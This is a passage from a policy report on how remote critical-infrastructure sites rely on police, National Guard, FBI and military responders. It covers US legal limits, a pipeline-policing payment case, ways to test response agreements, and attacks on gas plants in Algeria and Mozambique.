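The NRC's *Law Enforcement Response in Power Reactor Physical Protection Programs* (2025) acknowledges that license holders cannot compel police to maintain the capabilities in their agreements. The agency still expects police to honor their commitments because it believes officials use their best efforts in a real emergency. Most deputies probably do, but a county with one deputy on duty may be able to send only that one. Even if police are willing to help, planners still don't know how many officers would come or how soon.

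American courts give operators little more to rely on. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim much stronger than most operators would have. Jessica Gonzales had a restraining order against her estranged husband, and a Colorado statute told officers to use every reasonable means to enforce such orders. In June 1999 he took their three daughters. She contacted the police repeatedly over several hours, but they did not look for him, and he killed the girls. The Court held by seven votes to two that the Constitution's due process clause did not give her a right to have the order enforced. It cited a long tradition of police discretion, which applies even when a statute says that officers "shall" act. The Court had already held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution generally does not require the state to protect people from private violence.

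The *Castle Rock* opinion left states free to add duties under their own law. Many state courts start from the rule that police owe protection to the public at large and not to any particular person. Some make an exception where officials promised help to someone who then relied on the promise. A precise MOU might support a claim under that exception, which gives a county's lawyers another reason to prefer vague wording. Even a successful lawsuit would bring only money, years after the attack.

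A written agreement is also least reliable when many people need the police at once. The Hanford Patrol Training Academy's *Civil Unrest / Riot Control Preparation & Training*, a set of slides from the guard force at a federal nuclear site in Washington State, warns other such sites about relying on police through an MOU or a contract. During widespread unrest, police may be overwhelmed and protect businesses, schools and local government first, and federal officers or the National Guard could take days to arrive. The guard force is arguing for more riot training, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion fits how sheriffs set priorities and applies to paid contracts as well as free agreements.

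### Paying for police help

The West Valley agreement involves no payment, but some sites do pay for police support. They can hire off-duty deputies, fund permanent posts or reimburse the police for particular work.

An off-duty deputy hired through the sheriff's office usually keeps his police powers and his radio, and he is already at the site when the alarm sounds. At a hypothetical rate of $80 an hour, keeping one deputy on site around the clock costs about $700,000 a year. The sheriff may be able to call him away in an emergency, so the contract should cover recalls. It should also specify who pays if he injures someone. Hiring a deputy only for periods of higher risk, such as a week when a barrier is down for repair, is much cheaper.

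Funded posts add deputies to the county's regular force. The Department of Energy's *NCSO/NNSA Cooperative Agreement 2025* (2024) funds the sheriff of Nye County, Nevada, to respond to calls and enforce traffic law at the Nevada National Security Site. The Department of Energy's *Law Enforcement Services for the Hanford Site* (2012) announced a noncompetitive contract with the Benton County sheriff. The Forest Service's *Cooperative Law Enforcement Agreement* is a template for agreements with county sheriffs under a 1971 law. Unlike an MOU, a contract of this kind can be enforceable, at least to obtain a refund if the county leaves the posts empty.

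A county can also use a company's money for deputies to replace its own spending. Suppose a sheriff has 12 deputies and a company pays for five more. If the county then leaves five of its own vacancies unfilled, the company's money has added no protection for the site. The agreement should state how many deputies the county will pay for itself and how many will be on duty at night in the zone around the site. The same issue arises on a larger scale in counties that host large data centers.

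### Line 3: a company reimburses the police

Minnesota tried reimbursement on a large scale. In 2020 the state's Public Utilities Commission allowed Enbridge, a Canadian energy company, to replace and enlarge its Line 3 oil pipeline. The commissioners expected protests, and knew that public agencies in North Dakota had spent $38 million policing protests against the Dakota Access pipeline in 2016 and 2017. The permit required Enbridge to cover such costs through a Public Safety Escrow Account. Agencies submitted invoices, and a state-appointed manager decided which to pay.

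The news outlet Grist and the Center for Media and Democracy obtained all the invoices through a public records request. Enbridge paid a total of $8.6 million to 97 public agencies and a few private and nonprofit organizations.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wages, meals, lodging, mileage and similar costs of responding during construction | More than $5 million |
| Equipment | More than $1.3 million |
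| Planning, including training | More than $1.3 million |
| Response to human trafficking and sexual violence linked to the project | Nearly $250,000 |

The reporters could not separate the rest of the spending by type. The Department of Natural Resources received the most, $2.1 million, although it was also one of the main agencies monitoring the pipeline for environmental harm. Police and sheriffs' offices received at least $5.8 million. In Cass County, the money equaled more than a tenth of the sheriff's 2021 budget. Enbridge paid more than $79,000 for policing on June 7, 2021, when officers from at least 13 departments detained 186 people at a pump station.

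The account manager refused some claims. The permit limited equipment purchases to protective gear, so the account paid for riot suits and gas masks but not "less lethal" weapons. It did pay for training in the use of those weapons. The manager also rejected a county attorney's request for $27,000 to prosecute protesters.

Opponents of the pipeline objected that the money bought the police's loyalty. Winona LaDuke, an Anishinaabe activist arrested during the protests, said police had been more aggressive and that "they work for Enbridge". Five defendants in Aitkin County asked the court to dismiss their charges, arguing that the account had biased police and prosecutors and so violated their rights to due process and equal protection. Mara Verheyden-Hilliard, a lawyer for some of the protesters, feared the account would become a national model for companies facing local opposition.

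Enbridge replied that it had no say over which invoices the manager paid and the account spared communities a heavy cost. The Department of Natural Resources denied that Enbridge had ever directed the department's officers or that reimbursement had influenced its regulatory decisions. Aitkin County's sheriff said officers hadn't known about the reimbursement plan. Bill Johnson, the director of a national police association, told ABC News that the arrangement was not alarming and addressed realistic safety concerns.

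The invoices support part of the objection. Cass County billed more than any other county or city, over $900,000, although it had fewer mass demonstrations than some other areas. One of its invoices described a "proactive" safety patrol. Clearwater County had a number of protests and billed nothing. An independent manager can reject an improper invoice, but a sheriff who expects to be reimbursed for overtime can still assign more deputies to the pipeline than he would if the county were paying. The invoices are evidence that reimbursement affected the amount of policing, but not that it affected whom deputies arrested. Deputies might have sided with the company without reimbursement. Hubbard County's sheriff defended helping Enbridge partly because it was a big taxpayer, which it would have been without the account.

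The two sides also shared information, which an independent manager does not prevent. Grist found that an Enbridge employee passed on intelligence about protesters' camps, and ABC News reported that officials had given the company a list of people who attended a meeting of pipeline opponents.

An operator who wants help against armed intruders is in a less delicate position than a company facing protesters, who have a right to assemble. But the same deputies may one day police a protest at the operator's gate, so the form of payment matters. A fixed annual sum to the county for radios, rifle-rated armor or night training gives the sheriff no reason to make extra arrests, and the equipment serves everyone in the county. The county should publish the amounts, and the company should have no say over deployments. A fixed sum also arrives sooner than reimbursement. Simon, Kim and colleagues (2021),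 reporting for ABC News, counted only $2.9 million in payments by November 2021, when construction had ended, so some agencies apparently covered their own costs for months.

### Testing the agreement

The easiest way to test the line is for the alarm operator to call the dispatch center on the primary number, then on the backup radio, and ask the dispatcher to read back the site's name, address and gate. The arrival calculations for the invented site are based on the assumption that 95% of alarms reach the sheriff. Supporting that figure with the usual 95% confidence would require 59 tests in a row without a failure, or one a week for a little over a year.

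In a tabletop exercise, people from the site and each agency sit around a plan of the site while someone reads out events with their times. For example, at 2:00 the fence alarm sounds, at 2:02 the camera shows four people with rifles, and at 2:06 the telephone goes dead. At each step, the participants explain what they would do, whom they would call and how long it would take. The exercise takes only an afternoon and quickly exposes disagreements about who would command or whether deputies would wait outside. Its weakness is that people describe the response they hope for. The organizer can limit this by choosing a recent night at random and letting participants send only the deputies on that night's duty roster.

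Unannounced call-outs measure how many officers report and how quickly, which a tabletop exercise can't. The sheriff agrees to a window of a month or so, and on a night the officers don't know in advance, the dispatcher pages the tactical team. Members report to where they keep their equipment, someone records each arrival time, and they go home. They don't need to speed to the site. The dispatcher should identify the page as an exercise from the start, because a surprise call that leads armed officers to believe an attack is real could get someone killed.

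A full exercise puts deputies on the site with role players as the intruders. It should use deputies who have never visited and start with the patrol cars wherever they are, because a rehearsed team waiting at the gate will respond faster than deputies would in a real attack. Somebody must check every weapon for live ammunition, give the role players distinctive clothing and agree on a word that stops the exercise. Neighbors and the 911 center need to know about the exercise beforehand, and another agency should cover the county's calls while it runs. Twelve officers for six hours at $80 an hour cost $5,760, which the operator can afford to pay.

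The agreement has to provide for tests, or the police may reasonably decline to take part. At Fort St. Vrain, the fire district makes people available for a yearly briefing and periodic drills. After each test, both sides should record every fault, who will fix it and by what date. If the same fault turns up the following year, the exercises aren't getting faults fixed.

Outside auditors notice things that people at a site have stopped seeing. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported on visits to hospitals and medical buildings with large radioactive sources. At one, someone had written a lock's combination on the door frame. Another kept a device with a radioactive source on a wheeled pallet, down the hall from a loading dock. Lapses like these shorten the delay, and a deputy's response time matters very little if a thief can open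 the door in seconds and roll the source away. An auditor of the police agreement should therefore inspect the site as well as the paperwork.

### How an agreement decays

An agreement can become useless even if neither side breaks it. Officers retire, the county buys a new radio system, the operator changes the locks, and nobody thinks to update the MOU. The Fermilab letter is based on a Department of Energy order that requires such agreements. Only two years after Lockyer wrote the letter, Golden's *DOE O 473.1A, Physical Protection Program* (2021) and a companion order replaced that order. An outdated citation does no harm in itself, but it is an easily spotted sign that nobody has reread a document recently.

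How often to check depends on how quickly faults develop unnoticed. Suppose a backup radio fails at random about once every five years, and the operator repairs it whenever a test finds the fault. With a test every three years, the radio would be out of order about 25% of the time. Yearly tests reduce that to 9%, and monthly tests to less than 1%. The NRC's 2026 proposal would also drop the requirement for a testing program at source users' sites, on the grounds that normal operations exercise the equipment and reveal failures. That may be right for a door sensor that staff trip every morning, but it is much less convincing for a backup line, which nobody uses until the main one fails. The proposal would drop the requirement for backup communications as well, because source users must already be able to detect and respond to an unauthorized removal of material.

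Several other signs suggest that an agreement needs work:

- A new sheriff has taken office and has neither signed it nor visited.
- A contact in the document has left, or a listed night number goes to voicemail.
- No deputy on the present night shift has been inside the fence.
- The key in the gate box no longer opens the gate.
- The site has added a building that isn't on the sheriff's map.
- The county has cut a patrol shift since the last estimate of response time.

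An expiry date forces the parties to review the agreement. The Fort St. Vrain agreement ends after five years unless the parties renew it, while West Valley's runs until someone cancels it, with a review meeting at least once a year. Yearly meetings are better as long as they take place, and an expiry date is a useful backstop in case they don't. Under either system, the parties should meet within weeks of a new sheriff taking office.

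### Model terms

An operator could offer a sheriff the following terms as a first draft. A lawyer who knows the state's law on police liability and public records should review them before anyone signs.

1. Calling. The site's alarm operator calls the dispatch center on a listed number, or by radio if that fails. The two do not share a cable route. No manager has to approve the call.
2. Priority. When the alarm operator confirms intruders on camera, the dispatcher treats the call as a crime in progress.
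3. Planning estimate. An annex gives the number of deputies the sheriff expects to have in position, and the time in which they would get there on nine nights in ten. It is an estimate and not a guarantee. Both sides update it yearly from dispatch records.
4. Equipment. The annex lists the rifles, rifle-rated armor and night-vision equipment in the cars that would come.
5. Shortage. The dispatcher calls the site when fewer than two deputies are free to respond.
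6. Command. The senior deputy commands on arrival. The annex names who takes over when other agencies come.
7. Entry and force. State law and the sheriff's policy govern the use of force. The annex records whether deputies would enter if only intruders were inside.
8. Access. The operator keeps keys and a site plan in a box at the gate that deputies can open, and tells the sheriff before changing a lock.
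9. Hazards. The operator gives the sheriff a one-page hazard map and a telephone number that an engineer answers at night.
10. Radios. The parties test the backup link monthly, and test portable radios inside every building once a year.
11. Other agencies. The sheriff lists the agencies he would call. The operator seeks its own agreement with each. Its guards give no armed help off the site.
12. Training and tests. Deputies from every shift tour the site each year. The parties hold a tabletop exercise every year and a full exercise every two years.
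13. Costs. The operator pays for exercises and agreed equipment through the county's public budget. No payment depends on arrests or on the number of calls.
14. Confidentiality. The agreement contains nothing that would help an attacker if the county had to release it. The operator labels the annex as sensitive, and the county notifies it of any request for a copy.
15. Renewal. The agreement ends after three years unless both sides renew it. They meet within 30 days after a new sheriff takes office. Either may cancel with 90 days' notice.

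## What military and federal forces can do, and when

The FBI, the National Guard and federal troops are the strongest forces that might help a site, but they are usually the slowest to arrive. Part of the delay is legal, because the law determines who has to approve the use of soldiers. Published response times for the forces that can come are several hours.

### Federal troops and the Posse Comitatus Act

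The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 is named for the people a sheriff could call on to help keep the peace, and it makes using federal troops in that role a crime without special authority. There have been only a handful of known prosecutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters*, and compliance comes mostly from the military's own restraint. The small number of prosecutions is therefore not a sign of flexibility. An officer who gets a call at 2:00 a.m. about armed men at a substation is more likely to consult a lawyer than to send troops.

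The Act covers the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force. Courts have generally read it as a ban on activities such as searches, seizures and arrests, the Congressional Research Service notes, except where the Constitution or Congress expressly authorizes them. A few exceptions and gaps could matter to a remote site:

- The Insurrection Act lets the president use troops against a rebellion, or to enforce the law when ordinary means fail. The president must first order the people involved to disperse. Four people wrecking transformers would be gone before anyone had drafted the order.
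- A federal law on nuclear materials lets the attorney general ask the secretary of defense for help in an emergency, and the troops may then make arrests. It might apply to a theft of spent fuel, but not to an attack on a substation or a data center.
- Military doctrine lets commanders act to protect federal property, according to the Congressional Research Service. That could help a federal dam but not a private one.
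- The Coast Guard has its own power to enforce the law and is not bound by the Act, as the Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained* points out. Few remote sites are near a Coast Guard station.

*The 150-Year-Old Law that Governs Military's Role in Local Law Enforcement* (2025) describes how President Trump has tested the limits of the Posse Comitatus Act by expanding the military's presence inside the country. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the use of troops in Los Angeles had violated the Act, and the government appealed. Even if courts allow presidents much more freedom to use troops inside the country, a site under attack would gain little, because the order would still have to come from Washington.

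### What the nearest base may do

If a remote site is close to a military base, the base's commander may be able to help in an emergency. The Department of Defense directive *Defense Support of Civil Authorities (DSCA)* (2010, amended 2018) gives local commanders "immediate response authority". This lets them act without approval from above to save lives, prevent suffering or reduce great property damage when conditions are imminently serious and there is no time to ask.

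Wrecked transformers count as great property damage, but even then, troops may not use military power over civilians under the directive in a way that is "regulatory, prescriptive, proscriptive, or compulsory". A base 15 miles away could therefore send firefighters, medics and floodlights, but not soldiers to confront the intruders.

The request must come from a civil authority, such as the sheriff, not from the company. It can be oral at first, followed by a written request and an offer to reimburse the military. The commander decides how far from the base the help may go and should normally meet the military's own needs before the sheriff's. The commander must also report the response up the chain of command at once and review within 72 hours whether it is still necessary.

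Commanders also have an "emergency authority" that does allow force. They can use it to control large-scale, unexpected civil disturbances when local authorities can't and the president can't give permission in time, or to protect federal property when local authorities can't or won't. It does not cover a small armed raid on a private site.

Nearly all other armed help needs the secretary of defense's personal approval. Under the directive, only the secretary can approve lending weapons, or supporting police where a confrontation with civilians is reasonably likely, as it would be in any attack covered by this kind of planning. The request must be in writing, and officials weigh its legality, cost, appropriateness, effect on military readiness, risk to the troops and potential for lethal force. The Department of Defense publishes no standard time for this process. A companion instruction,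 the department's *Defense Support of Civilian Law Enforcement Agencies* (2013), gives the procedures for helping police.

An operator might try to save time by having the base store equipment at the site in advance, but it is unclear whether this is legal. An article published by the Marine Corps Association (2025) asks whether a unit may stage equipment in a civilian facility for a request it only expects to receive, and whether it may prepare without knowing that one will come. Inviting the base's fire and medical crews to tour the site raises fewer legal questions and would probably help more.

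### National Guard troops under a governor

The National Guard avoids most of these legal problems. Its members usually report to their governor, and the Posse Comitatus Act binds them only when the president has called them into federal service. Under state command, they can enforce the law if state law allows it, according to the Brennan Center. The Department of Defense directive also recognizes that state officials can order their own immediate response with Guard troops.

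Speed is the main difficulty. A sheriff's request normally goes through the county and state emergency managers to the governor, who calls up the National Guard, whose part-time members then have to assemble. Each state keeps a reaction force for emergencies, and the Guard's published goal is to have the first 75 to 125 soldiers at the scene within eight hours and up to 375 more within 24.

If the Guard's response time averaged eight hours, with the same 30% variation as in the earlier examples, a site's barriers would have to hold for about 14 hours after the alarm, rather than the invented site's 35 minutes, to give the Guard a 0.9 chance of arriving before the intruders finished.

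Approval alone can take longer than an attack. On January 6, 2021, the chief of the Capitol Police asked the commander of the District of Columbia National Guard for help at 1:49 p.m., as a crowd was breaking into the US Capitol. The commander later testified that permission to send his troops reached him at 5:08 p.m., three hours and 19 minutes later. Army officials dispute parts of his account. The District has no governor, so its Guard answers to the president through the Pentagon, and a state governor might well decide faster. But the Capitol had advantages that the operator of a pumping station couldn't count on. The troops were already on duty, their armory was about two miles from the building, and everyone involved could watch the attack on television.

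A Guard call-up can also weaken the local response, because some Guard members work as deputies or police officers. A planner can ask the sheriff how many deputies would leave if the governor mobilized the Guard.

The National Guard is more useful when there is time to prepare. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, several governors posted Guard soldiers at nuclear power plants, where they could respond to an alarm in minutes. A state might do the same for a critical substation after a specific threat, or after a first attack that left the site damaged and exposed. An operator who wants this option should find out now which state official would handle the request and what evidence of a threat the governor would want.

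### The FBI and its Hostage Rescue Team

FBI agents are civilian police officers, so the Posse Comitatus Act doesn't limit them. They can act whenever they have reason to think someone is committing a federal crime, and most serious attacks on infrastructure are federal crimes. Examples include causing more than $100,000 of damage to an energy facility and sabotaging a nuclear plant. The operator can call the nearest FBI field office directly, without a governor's permission.

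The nearest FBI agents may work in a small satellite office, where they mainly investigate crimes. The field offices' tactical teams are usually part-time, like rural police teams, and may have to cross a large state. The Hostage Rescue Team is full-time and much better trained and equipped. The FBI has long aimed to have it ready to leave its base in Virginia within four hours of notice. The team then has to fly in and drive from the airport.

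On January 15, 2022, a gunman took four people hostage in a synagogue in Colleyville, Texas, a suburb between Dallas and Fort Worth. Police received the first call at about 10:41 a.m. Local officers and agents from the FBI's Dallas office surrounded the building and negotiated while the FBI's Hostage Rescue Team flew in. The gunman released one hostage in the late afternoon. The other three escaped at about 9:00 p.m., more than ten hours after the call, and the team then went in and killed him.

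That was a good use of the team, because the gunman stayed where he was and the negotiators had reason to delay. The team would be just as useful if intruders at a remote site took the night shift hostage, but it would not protect equipment that they could destroy in half an hour.

| Force | Who has to approve armed help | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| Federal troops | The secretary of defense, and the president for civil disturbances | No standard time |
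| National Guard under state command | The governor | Goal: 75 to 125 soldiers within 8 hours, up to 375 more within 24 |
| FBI Hostage Rescue Team | FBI headquarters | Goal: ready to leave within 4 hours, plus travel |

### US missile fields: soldiers without the approval problem

US nuclear missile fields show how well a military response can work when nobody has to ask for permission. The Air Force keeps its land-based missiles in unstaffed underground silos spread around bases in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming. Its forces have to cover about 33,600 square miles (Noffsinger, *Initial operating capability of MH-139 Grey Wolf announced*). Each silo has alarms to detect intruders and heavy barriers, including a concrete and steel lid weighing more than 100 tons, to delay them until armed airmen arrive by road or helicopter. This isn't strictly offsite response, because the Air Force both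 runs the silos and employs the responders. The responders have clear legal authority to use force, and protecting the silos is their main job.

Even so, the Air Force spent years without helicopters that could do this properly. Roll Call's *Aging Helicopters Could Make U.S. Nukes Vulnerable to Terrorists* (2016) revealed that its Vietnam-era UH-1N Hueys fell short in the summer of 2015 in Mighty Guardian, a classified annual security exercise. Ryan Zinke, then Montana's congressman, told the newspaper that the Hueys failed every time the exercises used them. He said they lacked the range to reach distant silos and stay to fight, couldn't carry enough, and were not good enough at night or in bad weather.

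The aircraft also could no longer carry what the job required, because after 2001 the Air Force assigned more people to missile security and gave them heavier gear. A sheriff may have the same problem if he buys rifle-rated armor and shields for a tactical team that the county's helicopter could barely lift before.

Escorting warhead convoys was easier than responding to silo alarms, because the Air Force could put refueling points along a convoy's planned route, while an alarm can come from any silo at any time. In February 2016, Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James wrote to the chairman of a House subcommittee that the service could not make up for the shortfall in alarm response without a new helicopter. Admiral Cecil Haney, who led US Strategic Command, confirmed that the Huey did not fully meet the security requirements, but said the nuclear deterrent remained safe.

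The Air Force had known since 2004 that it needed to replace the Huey. Two generals told Congress that the helicopter did not meet the requirements for protecting the missile fields, but budget cuts paused the replacement effort in fiscal 2013, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Entering Unchartered Territory*. After the failed exercise, Haney asked for immediate action, and some members of Congress wanted to buy Black Hawks without a competition. The Pentagon decided to hold a normal competition anyway, according to the magazine's *Normal Competition for Huey Replacement*. The competition then stalled because no bidder's existing aircraft met the minimum requirements. The Air Force had asked for a helicopter that could carry nine combat-equipped troops at 135 knots (about 155 miles an hour) for at least three hours, according to the magazine's *USAF Tries Again on Huey Replacement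 Draft Request*.

Boeing won the contract in 2018 with the MH-139 Grey Wolf, a military version of a civilian helicopter. The program then ran into delays in civil certification and problems in testing. In early 2025, *MH-139A Grey Wolf*, a report by the Pentagon's independent testing office (DOT&E), listed several unresolved faults, including machine-gun malfunctions and an intercom that needed a redesign. Dust from rough landing sites could also get into the engines, a problem for an aircraft that has to land troops on open prairie. Operational testing ended that June and showed that the helicopter could meet its requirements, according to Noffsinger's *582nd HG completes MH-139 Initial Operational Test & Evaluation* (2025). *MH-139A Begins Initial Operational Test and Evaluation* (Defense Daily, 2025) reported that the tests included recapturing a launch site, so the Air Force evidently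 plans for the possibility that intruders get in before help arrives.

The Grey Wolf reached initial operational capability on August 10, 2026, meaning that at least one unit, the one at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, can use and maintain it. The Wyoming base was due to receive its first aircraft within weeks, followed by North Dakota, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MH-139 Reaches Initial Operational Capability*. The Air Force plans to buy 56, down from 84. The original goal was to reach initial operational capability in 2021. Breaking Defense's *MH-139 helo tasked with nuclear missile escort role is operational* (2026) cites a later official projection of 2023. It is still unclear when the last Huey will retire, according to Shephard's *USAF eyes sensor and weapon upgrades as MH-139A Grey Wolf achieves IOC*.

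Sources disagree on how much faster the new helicopter, the Grey Wolf, is than the Huey. Noffsinger, writing for the Air Force, calls it nearly 50% faster. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists top speeds of 167 and 149 miles an hour, a difference of 12%. A 12% increase in speed would shorten a hypothetical 60-mile flight by less than three minutes, while a 50% increase would shorten it by about eight. The larger figure may be for fully loaded aircraft, which is the more relevant comparison. The Grey Wolf can also carry about twice as many troops, which probably improves the defense more than the extra speed does, because more of them can fight as soon as they land.

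A civilian planner whose sheriff or state police can offer a helicopter should likewise ask how many armed officers it can carry to the site with their gear, whether it can fly there at night in freezing weather, and how long the crew needs to take off.

### In Amenas: an army outside the fence

The In Amenas gas plant, deep in the Algerian desert near the Libyan border, depended on soldiers it did not control. A joint venture of BP, Norway's Statoil (now Equinor) and Algeria's state company Sonatrach ran the plant. The venture secured the site itself with barriers, access control and unarmed guards, while the Algerian military was responsible for the area outside, the NZ Herald reported. The army was supposed to find and stop any serious attackers in the desert before they reached the fence.

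On January 16, 2013, about 32 militants drove to an Algerian gas complex without being stopped. They attacked a bus taking workers to the airport, then broke into the living quarters and the plant. Within 15 minutes they were in control, according to the BBC's *Algerian gas plant siege*. Almost 800 people were there. UPI (2013) reported that the attackers evidently had inside knowledge of the complex and its weak security. They rounded up the foreigners and strapped explosives to some of them.

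The siege lasted four days and ended when Algerian forces stormed the plant. Forty workers from ten countries died, along with 29 of the attackers.

*Publication of the investigation report on the In Amenas terrorist attack* (Statoil, 2013) summarizes an investigation that Statoil commissioned under Torgeir Hagen, a retired general who had led Norway's military intelligence service. The Algerian army failed to detect the attackers or keep them from reaching the site. The plant's own security measures could not withstand or delay an attack on that scale because they were designed on the assumption that the army's protection would work. Neither Statoil nor the joint venture had imagined a large armed force reaching the plant. The investigators concluded that the companies could not have prevented the attack, but questioned how heavily they had relied on the army.

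Those findings are consistent because the inner barriers mattered little unless the army failed to stop the attackers in the desert. If it failed, the plant had only those barriers left, and they were not built to delay 32 men with heavy weapons. A few more minutes of delay would not have saved the plant, but it might have given more people time to hide, which is how a number of workers survived.

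The operator could not make up for the army's failure with better warning either. Reuters' *Statoil reveals chronic weak security at Algerian plant before deadly attack* (2013) reports that the company missed several warning signs. But Ard's study of the case in *Intelligence Warning in the Corporate Sector* highlights the conclusion that companies in dangerous and uncertain places can't rely on intelligence for adequate warning. Hagen said that no military or other force can guarantee total protection, according to Fox News' *Norwegian report questions military security at Algeria gas facility*.

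Once the siege began, the companies mainly wanted to get their people out alive, while Algeria, which had fought a long war against Islamist insurgents, wanted to defeat the militants quickly and show that it didn't bargain with them. The operators had no say in the decision to attack. On the second day, helicopters fired on vehicles in which the militants were moving hostages, and many of the hostages died. UPI described militants using foreigners as human shields while gunships strafed the complex. The government presented the operation as a great victory. Fewer people might have died if the army had moved more slowly, or the militants might have blown up the plant with everyone inside.

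Security at Algerian plants improved after 2013, but in March 2016 militants fired explosives from a distance at Krechba, another gas plant that Statoil helped run, and then drove away. Three rounds hit the plant, but none of the 600 or so people there was hurt, according to Statoil's *Situation on Krechba plant in Algeria clarified*. As at Metcalf, the attackers never had to cross the fence, and they had left by the time soldiers took control of the area.

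### Afungi and Palma: when the company supports the soldiers

In Mozambique, the French company TotalEnergies tied itself much more closely to the troops protecting its site. It leads a $20 billion project to liquefy natural gas on the Afungi peninsula in Cabo Delgado, a northern province where an Islamist insurgency began in 2017. In August 2020 the company announced a security agreement under which the government would assign a Joint Task Force of soldiers and police to protect the site and the surrounding area. The project would provide logistical support, which in practice included food, housing and bonuses for the troops, on condition that they respected human rights.

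Attacks near the site led TotalEnergies to withdraw most of its staff around the start of 2021. The government promised to secure the area within 25 kilometers of the project, and on March 24 the company announced it would gradually resume construction. Insurgents attacked the nearby town of Palma the same day.

Several hundred troops were guarding the gas site, and the insurgents never captured it. Palma had far fewer defenders and fell within days. Nearly 200 people, many of them foreign contractors, took refuge in a hotel. A private military company working for the police flew some of them out in small helicopters. Others tried to escape by road, and insurgents ambushed their convoy. The government counted dozens of dead. A house-to-house survey that the journalist Alex Perry later organized put the number of civilians killed at nearly 1,200.

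The troops protected the plant, which was their priority under the agreement, but many of the people who built and supplied the project lived outside the fence. Planners who set the area a military agreement covers also decide, in effect, who will be outside it during an attack. TotalEnergies evacuated its remaining staff in early April and declared force majeure, which suspends contracts because of events outside a company's control. Rwandan troops arrived in July and helped push the insurgents back.

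The most serious allegations are against Mozambican soldiers based at the entrance to the gas site. In September 2024, Perry reported in Politico that they had detained villagers fleeing the fighting in mid-2021. Survivors he interviewed said the soldiers accused the men of being insurgents and held between 180 and 250 of them in shipping containers for about three months. They said the soldiers beat, starved and killed many of the men, and that only 26 survived.

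TotalEnergies replied that it had known nothing about such events and had no staff at Afungi at the time. It asked the Mozambican authorities to investigate. Journalists at Le Monde and elsewhere then reported on internal documents showing that the company had received complaints of other abuses by the task force. These documents make it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen abuse, though they don't prove that the company knew about the containers.

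Jean-Christophe Rufin, a doctor and former diplomat whom TotalEnergies had hired as a reviewer, advised in 2023 that the project should end its direct link with the Mozambican army. He warned that supporting the troops could make the project a party to the conflict. TotalEnergies says it stopped the payments later that year.

Several legal proceedings followed:

- Survivors of the Palma attack and relatives of victims filed a criminal complaint in France in October 2023. They accuse TotalEnergies of failing to protect its contractors and of refusing fuel to the rescue helicopters. In March 2025 French prosecutors opened a judicial investigation into possible involuntary manslaughter and failure to help people in danger. The company rejects the accusations and says that it helped evacuate more than 2,500 people.
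- Mozambique's attorney general opened an investigation into the container allegations, also in March 2025.
- The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, a legal nonprofit in Berlin, filed a complaint with French antiterrorism prosecutors in November 2025. It accuses TotalEnergies of complicity in war crimes, torture and enforced disappearance. The company denies this as well.

When the project formally restarted in January 2026, neither French case had reached trial, and the November complaint was only a request for prosecutors to act. The allegations had already contributed to the project's difficulties with its lenders. In December 2025 the British government withdrew $1.15 billion in promised support because it judged the risks had grown.

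A lawsuit over alleged abuses by soldiers guarding a facility can continue after the people who signed the security agreement have left. In 2001, villagers in the Indonesian province of Aceh sued ExxonMobil in a US court over killings and torture that they blamed on soldiers guarding its gas operations. The company denied responsibility and settled in 2023, shortly before the trial was due to begin.

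### What the Voluntary Principles ask of operators

The main international guidance on this problem is the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights. The US and British governments drew them up in 2000 with oil and mining companies and human rights groups. They cover the assessment of risks, relations with private guards, and relations with what they call public security, meaning soldiers and police. For public security, they ask a company to do the following:

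- Before making an arrangement, look into the human rights record of the forces involved and the causes of local conflict.
- Tell the government that it wants forces who are competent, and whose number and type are proportionate to the threat.
- Use its influence to keep out anyone credibly implicated in past abuses.
- Encourage the government to make the arrangements public, and consult regularly with people who live nearby.
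- Press for troops to use force only when strictly necessary, and not against people who are assembling peacefully.
- Consider how troops might misuse any equipment it provides, and monitor what they do with it.
- Record credible allegations of abuse, report them to the authorities, and press for an investigation.

Most of these are duties to ask, encourage and report, because a company can't give orders to an army. The principles are not a treaty. A company that ignores them faces no legal penalty under them, but can lose its membership of the initiative.

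The agreement at Afungi referred to the Voluntary Principles, and the project arranged human rights training for the troops. If the survivors' accounts are accurate, neither prevented the abuse. Monitoring was weak because the company had withdrawn its staff while the troops stayed at a site that still carried its name. An operator that follows the principles should therefore decide in advance who will monitor the soldiers if its own staff have to leave, and give villagers a way to complain without going through the soldiers. It should also limit its support for the troops to items such as food, medical care and radios, and record who received them.

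Supporters of the principles argue that a company that pays can insist on better conduct, and that soldiers without food or pay are more likely to rob the people around them. Rufin argues instead that each payment ties the company more closely to whatever the troops do next. Conditions on the money only work if the company is prepared to stop paying. That threat is least believable during an insurgency, when abuse is most likely, because the company could lose the only armed force between its staff and the attackers.

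## Deciding how much police help a site may count on

An operator must decide how much outside help to assume even when the nearest soldiers are hours away and its agreement with the sheriff is not binding. Most operators can decide this themselves, but a reactor operator needs a regulator's permission, called credit for law enforcement, to count expected police help as part of the site's required defense. The NRC has debated this credit for years. Its papers concern plants with large guard forces, but much of the reasoning applies to any site that hopes to rely on police.

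### Two rules that left police out

In 2007 the NRC defined the design basis threat as the attackers that private guards should reasonably have to defend against. In 2009, while explaining a new security rule, it added that a reactor's ability to defeat those attackers did not depend on outside responders. The NRC acknowledged in 2025 that it had read the two rules together as requiring a guard force that could win without police. It expected police to come but treated their help as an addition to a defense that was already sufficient.

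In October 2018 the commissioners who head the agency asked the staff to recommend ways of giving operators credit for police help. They pointed to an emergency planning rule that presumes state and local officials will use their "best efforts" to protect the public in a real emergency.

### Measuring the defense in hours

At the invented site, an attack succeeds as soon as the intruders wreck the equipment. Defenders at a reactor can have more time, because the fuel may take hours to overheat after the cooling equipment fails. In that time, operators may be able to connect another pump. US plants added backup pumps and generators, some of them portable, after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, but operators can't use this equipment while they are under fire.

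Reactor planners therefore work with target sets, the smallest combinations of equipment and operator actions that attackers would have to defeat to seriously damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. For each set, engineers estimate the time to core damage. They can compare this with the security bounding time, which runs from the start of an attack until the site, with police help, has ended the interference and completed its protective actions.

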